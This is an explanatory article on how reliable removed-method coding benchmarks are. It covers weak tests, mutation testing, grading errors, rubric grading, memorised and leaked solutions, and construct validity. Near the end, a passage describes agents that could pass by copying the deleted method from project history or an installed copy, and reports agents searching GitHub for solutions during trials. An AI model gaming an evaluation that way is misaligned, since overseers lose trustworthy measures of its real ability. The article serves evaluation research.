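### What a pass establishes

The shop's two tests try two carts: a member's order of 6,000 cents and a member's order of 2,000 cents. People who hear that an answer passed often assume something stronger:

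| Claim about the new code | Does it follow from a pass? | How it could be false in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It returns the right amounts for the two tested carts | Yes | |
| It behaves like the reference implementation for every cart | No | It uses `> 5000`, so it differs at exactly 5,000 cents |
| It does what the shop wants | No | The developers' own rule has a bug, and the new code repeats it |
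| The developers would accept it | No | It copies the discount rule instead of calling `apply_discount` |

An answer with `> 5000` differs from the reference implementation, but whether it is wrong depends on what the shop promised its members. If the terms say "over 50 euros", the model's code is right and the developers' code has a bug. The two tests can't show which version is right. If the developers had added a test that expects the discount at exactly 5,000 cents, code that correctly follows those terms would fail it.

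Some reference implementations contain bugs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, wrote their own solutions to all 164 HumanEval problems, compared the results, and found faults in 18 of the official solutions. One date-checking function was missing a pair of brackets, so it applied the limit for 30-day months to every month and rejected 31 December. None of HumanEval's tests exposed the mistake. Popular projects probably have a smaller share of faulty methods because their users report bugs, but they will still have some.

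### Why benchmarks stopped comparing text

Earlier benchmarks compared the text of the model's code with the original method instead of running it. Concode, for example, used BLEU for this comparison. A later measure, CodeBLEU, also compares the structure of the code and how values pass between variables. Both BLEU and CodeBLEU can score incorrect code above correct code.

The shop example shows how this happens even with a simpler measure, the Jaccard index from the section on RepoCoder, counting only words and numbers. The correct answer that uses a loop and the reference implementation have 11 of their 13 different words and numbers in common, so the index is 0.85. An answer that copied the reference but wrote `price + quantity` instead of `price * quantity` would contain the same words and numbers and score 1.00, but it would wrongly charge 3,002 cents for two items at 3,000 cents each.

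Liang and colleagues give two examples of CodeBLEU scores from a line-completion benchmark. A generated line that differed from the original only in the name of a temporary variable scored 58 out of 100, even though it did exactly the same thing. Another line scored 77 with the wrong number for the size of part of a neural network.

Text similarity can also hide large differences between models. *RepoMasterEval* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) scored models on 115 Python tasks using both text similarity and tests. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had almost the same Jaccard similarity, at 0.34 and 0.33. But GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 35.3% of the tasks and GPT-4 on only 20.0%, partly because GPT-4 kept adding explanations and repeating code from the prompt, which caused syntax errors in the file.

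### Wrong answers that pass

Running the code avoids penalizing a correct rewrite for being worded differently from the original, but the result is only as reliable as the tests. HumanEval was the first well-known example of a benchmark with too few tests. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released HumanEval+, which keeps the same problems but increases the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764.

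Their tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT read each reference solution and write about 30 inputs. EvalPlus then generated up to 1,000 more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The researchers corrected the faulty reference solutions, then used the reference solutions to produce the expected outputs. For 83 problems, they also specified which inputs are valid, so that a function meant for positive numbers would not fail because of a negative one.

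| Model, in 2023 | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Share of wrong answers that HumanEval accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 16% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 7% |

The last column follows from the other two if HumanEval+ judges every answer correctly. GPT-4, for example, gave wrong answers to 23.8% of the problems, and HumanEval accepted just over half of those answers. The same tests probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, because a weak model's wrong answer often fails on almost any input, while a strong model's may fail only on an unusual input, such as an empty list. Phind-CodeLlama is an exception, since it was about as good as ChatGPT but HumanEval accepted only 13% of its wrong answers.

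One of ChatGPT's false passes was a function meant to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted them correctly but then converted the list to a set, which doesn't preserve order in Python. The extra tests also changed the ranking. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT had tied on HumanEval, with Phind-CodeLlama just behind, but both CodeLlama models beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+.

Better tests have since lowered agents' scores on issue fixing too. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 *patches* (proposed code changes) written by 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

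Some of these rejections are debatable. In the paper's main example, Django has to pass a database password to another program as text. The developers' repair converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches did not, so they fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. The request, as the paper summarises it, does not mention such passwords. The researchers also inspected their tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the developers' repair. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks would lower the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

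### Mutation testing

Builders can measure the quality of their tests before any model writes an answer. In *mutation testing*, they plant small faults in the reference implementation and count how many of them the tests catch. It works like this:

1. Copy the reference implementation and make one small change, such as replacing `>=` with `>` or deleting a line. The changed copy is a *mutant*.
2. Put the mutant into the project and run the tests.
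3. If any test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. If all the tests pass, the mutant has *survived*.
4. Do the same with many other mutants. The *mutation score* is the share that the tests killed.
5. Write new tests to catch the survivors, and run everything again.

Suppose `apply_discount` is the target method and the shop's two tests are the only tests. The correct amounts are 5400 for the large order and 2000 for the small one.

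| Change to `apply_discount` | Large member order | Small member order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 5000` becomes `> 5000` | 5400 | 2000 | survives |
| `member and` deleted | 5400 | 2000 | survives |
| `and` becomes `or` | 5400 | 1800 | killed |
| `subtotal -` becomes `subtotal +` | 6600 | 2000 | killed |
| `// 10` becomes `// 11` | 5455 | 2000 | killed |

The mutation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The mutant without `member and` would cost the shop money by giving the discount to every customer who spends enough, but it survives because both tests use a member. Two more tests would raise the score to 100%: one with a non-member who spends 6,000 cents, and one with a member who spends exactly 5,000.

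Wu and colleagues used this method for RepoMasterEval, which has 288 tasks from six Python and TypeScript projects. The projects' 1,105 tests had an average mutation score of 73.6% in Python and 58% in TypeScript. Language models and developers then wrote 186 more tests, which raised the scores to 84.5% and 68.2%. The pass rates of all ten models fell by 1.9 to 6.9 percentage points. The original tests most often missed deleted lines and changed comparisons, such as `>` in place of `>=`. Most of the tasks hide only part of a function (13% of the Python tasks hide a whole one), so the drop may be a different size on benchmarks that remove whole methods.

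A score of 100% is not always possible, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. For instance, `subtotal > 4999` gives the same result as `subtotal >= 5000` for any whole number of cents, so no test can distinguish them.

Mutants also resemble the developers' solution, while a model may write something quite different. If `total` is the target method, no mutant will have the `> 5000` mistake, because the method's two-line body contains no threshold. But a model that writes the discount rule into `total` itself can still make that mistake. Yu, Cao and colleagues partly avoided this problem in SWE-ABS by having a language model invent plausible but wrong repairs, instead of only swapping symbols.

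### Line coverage and the number of tests

Benchmark papers more often report *line coverage*, the share of lines that the tests run, or the number of tests. Both are easier to measure than a mutation score but are weaker evidence that the tests would catch a mistake.

The shop's two tests run every line of `apply_discount` and both sides of its `if`, but miss two of the five planted faults. A test can run a line without checking its effect, as the receipt test does. In RepoMasterEval, the added tests raised mutation scores by about ten points in each language, but coverage rose only from 71% to 72% in Python and did not change in TypeScript. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites earlier research in which the number and quality of *assertions* (the statements that compare a result with the expected one) predicted how well tests find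 faults, while coverage did not.

EvalPlus allows a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the 764 tests per problem to a small set in several ways and scored GPT-4 with each set:

| Tests kept | Average number per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to keep the same branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to kill the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
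| Enough to do both and catch the same wrong answers from other models | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All | 764 | 76.2% |

The test set chosen to kill mutants exposed more than twice as many false passes as the set chosen for coverage, though the two sets were almost the same size. A set of 16 well-chosen tests was nearly as effective as a set of 764.

In the SWE-ABS experiments, too, adding tests for lines that no test had run made little difference. The number of tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch rose from 190 to 198. Tests aimed at planted faults raised it to 251.

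The number of tests can be just as misleading. One RepoMasterEval project had 608 tests and a mutation score of 61.5%, while another had 69 tests and a score of 83.0%. Tests written for other parts of a project can also catch some faults. The same paper on Claude's tests cites a study of the build tool Apache Ant, in which the whole test suite caught 44 of 55 mutants and the tests for the changed code caught 35. REPOCOD's many indirect tests probably help in the same way, but measuring how much would require a mutation score, which Liang and colleagues do not report.

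### Right answers that fail

Adding tests reduces false passes but gives right answers more chances to fail. In February 2026, OpenAI looked for false fails in SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of these tasks:

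- **35.5%** had narrow tests. For a task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
- **18.8%** had wide tests. A task in the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- **5.1%** had other faults.

These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed. The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

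Another check found far fewer false fails. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR had maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of them. The two results are compatible, because METR's sample was small and OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks with many failures. Maintainers may also reject a working patch for reasons such as style.

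OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. Agents that could run the tests and read the code reviewed tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken (27.4%). Engineers, five per task, classified 249 as broken (34.1%). The faults included misleading prompts and tests too weak to catch an incomplete answer, as well as overly strict tests and incomplete prompts. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

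Models can pass some of the tasks labeled "broken." The best score across all tasks had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if models failed every broken one. Even by the agents' lower count, models must have passed more than a quarter of the broken tasks. They probably passed some because the tests were weak, and others by guessing or remembering the missing details. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an unofficial audit that classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

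The kinds of fault that OpenAI found also occur in removed-method benchmarks, but its percentages don't apply to them. The signature prevents failures like the one over `get_annotation`, but wide tests can still be a problem. In an issue-fixing benchmark, developers wrote the tests to check one change, whereas a removed method may have tests from the project's whole history. Those tests probably cover more of the method's behaviour, so there should be fewer false passes but more requirements that the docstring doesn't mention.

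### How grading errors change a score

Suppose that a model's answer is right for a share $p$ of the tasks. The tests accept a share $a$ of the wrong answers and reject a share $b$ of the right ones. The benchmark then reports

$$\text{observed} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The first term counts right answers that pass, and the second counts false passes. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$, the results are:

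| True success rate $p$ | Observed score | Share of passes that are wrong answers | Share of fails that are right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.575 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.70 | 0.725 | 8% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.913 | 1% | 54% |
| 1.00 | 0.950 | 0% | 100% |

The score is too high when the true rate of correct answers is below 0.80, because false passes then outnumber false fails, and too low when the rate is above 0.80. At 0.80 the two kinds of error cancel out, so the score is right even though the tests grade 8% of the answers wrongly.

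Score differences between models also shrink, because each percentage point of real improvement adds only $1 - a - b$, or 0.75, of a point to the score. When a model is right 95% of the time, more than half of its failures are false fails, which reflect flaws in the tests rather than in its code. A perfect programmer would score 95%, and a model could score higher only by also meeting requirements missing from its instructions.

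If $a$ and $b$ are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With the values above, the best PolyCodeEval score, 71.7%, would correspond to a true rate of 69%. If the tests accepted half of the wrong answers instead of a fifth, the true rate would be 48%. Accepting half is plausible. HumanEval's tests accepted 51% of GPT-4's wrong answers, and the drop in the top agent's score under SWE-ABS implies that SWE-bench Verified's tests accepted 44% of wrong answers, if the new tests were always right and the old ones rejected no right answers. PolyCodeEval's tests may be better or worse than either.

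The formula also uses the same $a$ and $b$ for every model and task, but both vary. In the EvalPlus results, $a$ was much higher for GPT-4 than for StarCoder. False fails tend to cluster in a few tasks whose tests reject nearly every right answer. More attempts at these tasks help little, so pass@$k$ may stay below 100% even when $k$ is high.

### Security, speed and readability

A method can return the right result for every ordinary input and still have faults. Suppose a shop's method finds orders by pasting the customer's name into a database query. It passes a test that uses the name "Smith", but a customer who types database commands into the name field might be able to read other people's orders. Yu, Cao and colleagues warn that patches accepted by weak tests may lack input checks and so create security holes. They did not measure how often this happens, and an ordinary pass rate does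 not show it.

Tests catch slow code only if it exceeds a time limit. A version of `total` that counted cents one at a time would pass both of the shop's tests. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's human-written reference solutions, three of which were too slow on inputs of a reasonable size.

Readability is harder to measure, but length gives a rough indication. On REPOCOD, with search results from the project as context, GPT-4o's passing answers were about 1.3 times as long as the developers' versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 1.4 to 1.6 times as long. With the current file as context instead, GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter than the developers' versions. Longer code is not always worse, and newer models may write differently.

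METR had four maintainers review 265 model-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model patches that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

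The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. None of the models could revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. A removed-method answer replaces only one method body, so some of the maintainers' complaints, such as changes to unrelated code, can't apply to it. But an answer that copied the discount rule into `total` would still pass the tests, and a maintainer could object to the copying.

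### Grading with rubrics

Some benchmarks now also grade these qualities. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote a *rubric*, or list of grading criteria, for each task. Ordinary tests check behaviour, scripts check which files the agent changed, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

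Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which would stop a maintainer from accepting the code, or a less serious point with a weight. An answer that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets. In the shop, "calls `apply_discount` instead of copying the rule" could be a blocker, and "uses clear variable names" a minor point. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* is an outside description of a later version, and it notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

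Code can work and still fail a rubric. One task is to write a new function that prints warnings and use it throughout the project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the answer failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably insist on using the function for every line, though another might accept the code as written.

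Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are subjective. To find weaknesses, they had each task's author try to get a bad solution accepted and a good but unusual one rejected. They also use a language model to adapt tests to the names and wording in an agent's code. This should keep many correct solutions from failing, but a careless adaptation could let faulty code pass.

Outsiders can't easily check how well this works, because Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks. The company's main evidence is a comparison with SWE-Bench Pro, but in its announcement it describes the same 81% figure as a reduction in false passes in one place and as a reduction in all grading errors in another.

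Rubrics also take a lot of work. Each FrontierCode task took its maintainer more than 40 hours. At that rate, rubrics for REPOCOD's 980 methods would take over 39,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

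## Remembered and leaked solutions

A model can pass every test because it remembers the developers' code. Any benchmark that uses public projects carries this risk, but it is unusually high for removed-method tasks. The answer is a published method, often from a popular project, and in the original file it comes directly after the signature and docstring that the model receives. Language models are trained to continue text, so a model whose training data included the file was trained to follow `def total(self):` and the original docstring with the developers' code.

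Most model developers do not publish their training data, but The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, gives an idea of what it contains. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2 for material from six bug-fixing benchmarks and found at least 85% of each benchmark's projects and between 62% and 79% of the project developers' repairs. Removed-method benchmarks use similar projects and sometimes the same ones. For example, both REPOCOD and SWE-bench Verified include Astropy and Flask.

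The original docstring adds to the risk that a model will recall the method from its training data. *Code-QA-Bench* describes natural-language text as the part of a project most susceptible to memorisation, so it removes documentation to measure the effect.

### What a model can remember

Suppose the shop is a popular open-source project and a model sees only `cart.py`, which does not contain the 5,000-cent threshold. The model might write the developers' two lines exactly, including the call to `apply_discount`, which is *verbatim recall*. It might instead write its own loop that gives members 10% off from 5,000 cents. This is *recall of the logic*, because the threshold must come from memory or a lucky guess. Or it might never have seen the body of `total`, but know from the shop's manual that `pricing.apply_discount` calculates member prices. This is *familiarity* with the project, which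 a programmer who has worked with the shop's code for a year also has.

Whether these make a score misleading depends on what the score is used for. If people want to know how well a model can help with scikit-learn, the score should reflect familiarity with scikit-learn but not recall of a particular method body, because scikit-learn already has that method and its developers need new ones. If a company wants to know how a model will handle its private code, all three can make the score too high. They can also distort a comparison between two models if one trained on more of the benchmark's projects.

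### Comparing models before and after they saw the code

A model that writes the same code as the developers may have remembered it or worked it out. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tried to distinguish these cases by comparing versions of the same model from before and after a late stage of training. The later version had trained on a particular set of functions that the earlier version had not seen, or had seen less often.

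The researchers used functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained meaningful logic, such as fixed business rules. Each version received a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, without the docstring, and wrote the body. A coding agent then ran the original and both answers on about ten different inputs. It compared what they returned, which errors they raised and what else they changed. For an original function $x$ and an answer $y$, the similarity is

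$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{\text{inputs on which } x \text{ and } y \text{ behave identically}}{\text{all inputs tested}}$$

Meeus and colleagues counted a function as *functionally memorised* if three conditions held:

- The later version's answer had a similarity of at least 0.8.
- The earlier version's answer had a similarity below 0.8.
- The later version's answer had a BLEU score below 0.75, so its text was not a near copy.

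Suppose the agent tries ten carts, four of which are small orders from members. The later version writes its own loop with the right threshold and matches the original on all ten, for a similarity of 1.0. The earlier version gives every member the discount, so it gets the four small orders wrong and scores 0.6, and the function counts as memorised.

Across four open models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. One of these functions originally contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of OLMo-3-32B organised the code completely differently, but its answer behaved like the original on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version's answer never did. For OLMo-3-32B overall, comparing the text would have missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour only the later version reproduced.

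If the highest rate held for a removed-method benchmark, about 3 points of a 70% score would depend on this kind of memory. The true figure could be higher. OLMo-3-32B memorised 20% to 70% more functions than the 7B version, so larger commercial models may remember more. In the Python data, the functions that the model reproduced in different words had an average of 83 others with similar meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. Popular methods probably have many such counterparts, so models may memorise them more often. The figure could also be lower, because a benchmark supplies the docstring, which often lets a model write the method correctly without remembering it.

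The comparison also has a weakness that Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. The later version had been trained on other code besides the functions under study, so it may sometimes have succeeded because it had become better at programming in general.

### Evidence from SWE-bench Verified

The best-known evidence about commercial models comes from issue fixing. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, its analysis used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task. GPT-5 had the developers' fix and could vary its prompts across 15 rounds. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

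GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a Django task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI did not report how many tasks the models could reproduce in this way, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may still solve the task without relying on memory.

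In at least one case, a model's reasoning included remembered information. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not mention. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer could know this from Django's release notes, so the memory is closer to familiarity with Django than to recall of the repair. It still makes the score misleading, because the task is set before that release and nobody could have learned the name from the description.

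OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model recited a complete repair from it.

Wu, He and colleagues estimated how much such exposure affects scores by recalculating them without the tasks whose repairs had probably been in a model's training data. For the best system built on each model, the relative drop was 42.5% with GPT-4 (2023), 10.3% with GPT-5, and as little as 5.2% with Doubao-Seed (2025).

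Part of this drop has nothing to do with memory, because the remaining tasks are harder. For Doubao-Seed, 15% of them would take a person more than an hour, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. The last column below shows what each system would have scored on the remaining tasks if it had kept its original success rate at every level of difficulty:

| Model | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Remaining tasks, expected from difficulty |
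|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

Difficulty explains about a quarter of GPT-4's drop and more than half of Doubao-Seed's. The unexplained part is 7 points for GPT-4, 4 for GPT-5 and less than 2 for Doubao-Seed. With so few tasks, the unexplained drops for GPT-5 and Doubao-Seed could be due to chance.

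Wu, He and colleagues interpret the downward trend as a sign that newer models generalise better. The trend does not show that newer models remember less, because a strong model may remember many repairs that it could have written unaided, and those memories would not raise its score.

### New projects that contain old code

Memory can also affect benchmarks built from projects that are newer than a model's training data. To test whether a model has trained on a project, BenchChecker looks for unusual words that recur in the project's code but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. It gives the model the code before such a word and counts how often the model produces the word. If the model would guess right with probability $P_0$ in an unfamiliar project, the chance of at least $k$ hits in $n$ attempts is

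$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With a guessing rate of 10%, for example, five hits in 20 attempts give $p = 0.043$, and four give $p = 0.13$. Wu, He and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as strong evidence that the model has seen the project. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

They applied the test to RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark in which the model predicts a line that uses another file. Its 580 projects date from October to December 2023, around or after the reported training cutoffs of the three older models they tested. The test flagged 78 projects for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o. These are 12% to 14% of the projects, though the researchers describe them as approximately 15%. Chance alone could account for up to 5%, or 29 projects.

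The likely cause is reused code. One project that the test flagged for all three models combines several Java teaching projects, and GitHub has hosted a project with the same name and similar content since 2018. The models' rate of exact matches was up to 60% higher on projects flagged as familiar than on those that seemed new. Memorization may not explain all of that difference, because common teaching code is also easier to predict.

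### Answers that differ from the original

*SWE Atlas* reports no clear sign of memorisation in its own benchmark, which includes questions about code and tasks in which an agent reorganises existing code or writes tests. The paper compares the lines that each passing answer added with those in the reference solution, using the Jaccard index, on which a copied solution would score close to 1.

| Task | Agent | Average Jaccard index |
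|---|---|---|
| Reorganising code | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Reorganising code | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 0.35 |
| Writing tests | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 0.11 |
| Writing tests | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 0.08 |

These figures are good evidence against widespread verbatim copying, especially for the tests. The overlap in reorganised code is larger than it may seem, since two solutions of equal length share about two thirds of their lines at an index of 0.51 and about half at 0.35. Some of that overlap is unavoidable because both solutions move the same existing code. An average can also hide a few copied answers.

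Comparing text cannot rule out that a model remembered the logic of a solution. The same kind of check missed over 90% of the functions that OLMo-3-32B had functionally memorised. The SWE Atlas team accepts that its results do not prove that there was no contamination.

A model that calls `apply_discount` without having seen it may remember the name, but it may also have guessed it, as models can guess many names. EvoCodeBench provides a useful baseline because Li and colleagues built it from projects newer than the training data of the models then available. GPT-4 used 21.6% of the reference implementations' dependencies when given only a signature and a description, and 68.2% when also given the rest of the file. On an older project, a model's use of unseen names would therefore suggest memory only if it used clearly more than about a fifth of the dependencies, and even then the older project's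 names might be easier to guess.

### Leaks from the project itself

A model with no memory of the original method can still find the solution, or much of it, elsewhere in the project. Suppose the shop's developers wrote `total` in 2019 and added gift orders in 2022, reusing the same two lines. A benchmark that takes the latest version of the shop and deletes `total` leaves the 2022 copy in place. Copying a similar method is often reasonable, but the 2022 copy did not exist when the developers wrote `total`.

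In *HumanEvo*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such later code. They collected 200 Python and 200 Java functions and tested seven models on each function twice, once with context from the latest version of the project and once with the whole project returned to its state just before the developers added the function. In a Django task from January 2019, a search of the latest version found a function from September 2022, and the model then wrote the right code. This is little evidence that the model could have done so with the code available in 2019.

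The latest version raised scores by 10.0% to 61.1% in relative terms, so a model that solved 20% of the tasks in the older version would solve between 22% and 32% in the latest one. Switching to the older version lowered the models' success rate by an average of 14.0% on functions that depended only on their own class and by 30.9% on functions that used code outside their class.

Using the latest version can also make a task harder. In another Django example, the developers had later deleted a function very similar to the target, so a search could no longer find it. Overall, the models still did better with the latest code.

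Leaks may not explain all of the difference. If the shop's developers had added `total` and `apply_discount` in the same change, returning to the state before that change would remove the helper as well. The model would then have to work without a helper that the developers could have written first. This could help explain why functions with outside dependencies lost more. Later code is also legitimate context if the aim is to test whether a model can restore a missing part of a project as it is today. It inflates the score only if people read the score as a measure of the ability to write something new.

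An agent can access more of the project than a model given a fixed prompt. The project's history normally contains earlier versions of its files, including the deleted method body. Installing the project can also leave a second, complete copy of the code on the machine. An agent that finds either copy could pass by copying the method. Copying would be just as easy in a new or private project that no model has trained on.

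The SWE Atlas team deleted each project's history to keep agents from reading later changes. Its agents still had internet access, so the team searched their records for attempts to look up solutions and found that agents had searched GitHub for content in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) turned off network access both while agents worked and during grading. Deleting the history and turning off network access don't remove an installed copy of the code, so builders of removed-method tasks have to look for one separately.

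### New projects, private code and rewriting

The most direct way to keep a model from relying on remembered solutions is to use code it cannot have seen. For the first release of EvoCodeBench, Li and colleagues chose 25 projects created between October 2023 and February 2024, because the newest training data they knew of ended in September 2023. GPT-4 solved 7.3% of these tasks without context, compared with 17.4% on DevEval, which uses older projects. GPT-4 may have scored lower on EvoCodeBench because it remembered fewer solutions, but the two benchmarks also differ in their projects and descriptions.

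Models with later training data may have seen the projects in that first release, so Li and colleagues planned to replace the projects regularly. They warn that scores from different releases are not comparable. A drop from one release to the next could mean that the earlier score relied on memory or that the new tasks are harder. Researchers could check by testing a model whose training data predates both releases on each of them. Replacing projects also does not solve the problem of reused code. Li and colleagues excluded forks, which are direct copies of whole projects, but a new project can still contain old code.

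Private code avoids some of these problems, and OpenAI recommends more privately written benchmarks, though it calls the approach resource-intensive. Outsiders cannot inspect such tasks for faulty tests or descriptions, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. Company code may also include pieces of public projects. As a compromise, SWE Atlas used public projects with licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. It expected companies to leave such projects out of their training data, but could not confirm that they did.

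OpenAI also suggests that benchmark builders protect their files with passwords or add a *canary string*, a unique marker that lets model developers filter the files out of training data. Neither protects removed-method tasks very well, because the answer is also in the original project, which has no password or marker.

Other builders change the text around the answer. Zheng and colleagues had programmers rewrite every docstring, partly to reduce leakage, and Yang and colleagues generated new descriptions for PolyCodeEval. The signature and surrounding code can still help a model reproduce the original, and Yang and colleagues say they cannot fully exclude memorisation. Builders could also rename `total`, `Cart` and `apply_discount` throughout the project, which would make verbatim recall less likely. But the functional-memorisation study suggests that models can reproduce logic in a very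 different form, so new names might not be enough. Renaming would also remove the benefit of knowing the library, which some users want the benchmark to measure.

A stricter approach would change what the code does. If builders raised the shop's discount threshold to 7,000 cents and updated the helper, documentation and tests to match, a model that answered from memory would fail, while one that read the project could still pass. But builders would have to make and check such changes for every task, and there may be nothing they can sensibly change in a method that follows a public standard, such as a date format.

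## What a score predicts about other programming work

Even when the tests are good and the model hasn't memorized the answers, the score measures only how often a model can rewrite a removed method from its documentation. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as which model a shop's developers should use to find bugs or add a gift-order feature.

A coding benchmark has *construct validity* if its scores measure the ability they are meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A test of coding ability should cover the important parts of coding. Its scores should agree more with those of other coding tests than with those of tests of unrelated abilities, and they should predict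 how well models do in real use. Of the 445 benchmark papers the paper reviewed, 53.4% gave such evidence.

### Three tasks from the same Django methods

Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at JetBrains, tested whether progress on one coding task carries over to others. They chose Django because it supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If training for SWE-bench improves programming in general, models should also get better at other work on Django.

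Each of the 359 mostly short methods in their test set appears in three tasks:

- **Method generation** is the removed-method task. The model gets the signature, a generated docstring and the rest of the file.
- **Method completion** gives the model the file up to about the middle of the method, without the generated docstring, and asks for the remaining lines.
- **Program repair** gives the model the whole file with one broken method, plus the error messages from the tests. The model has to find the method and correct it. Most of the broken versions are failed answers by other models.

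For comparison, the researchers also used 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles that its builders keep adding to.

The seven models tested were open models that other groups had trained further on records of agents fixing issues. The table shows how each model's score differs from that of the model it was based on, in percentage points. The SWE-bench scores come from the groups' own reports.

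| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
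| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

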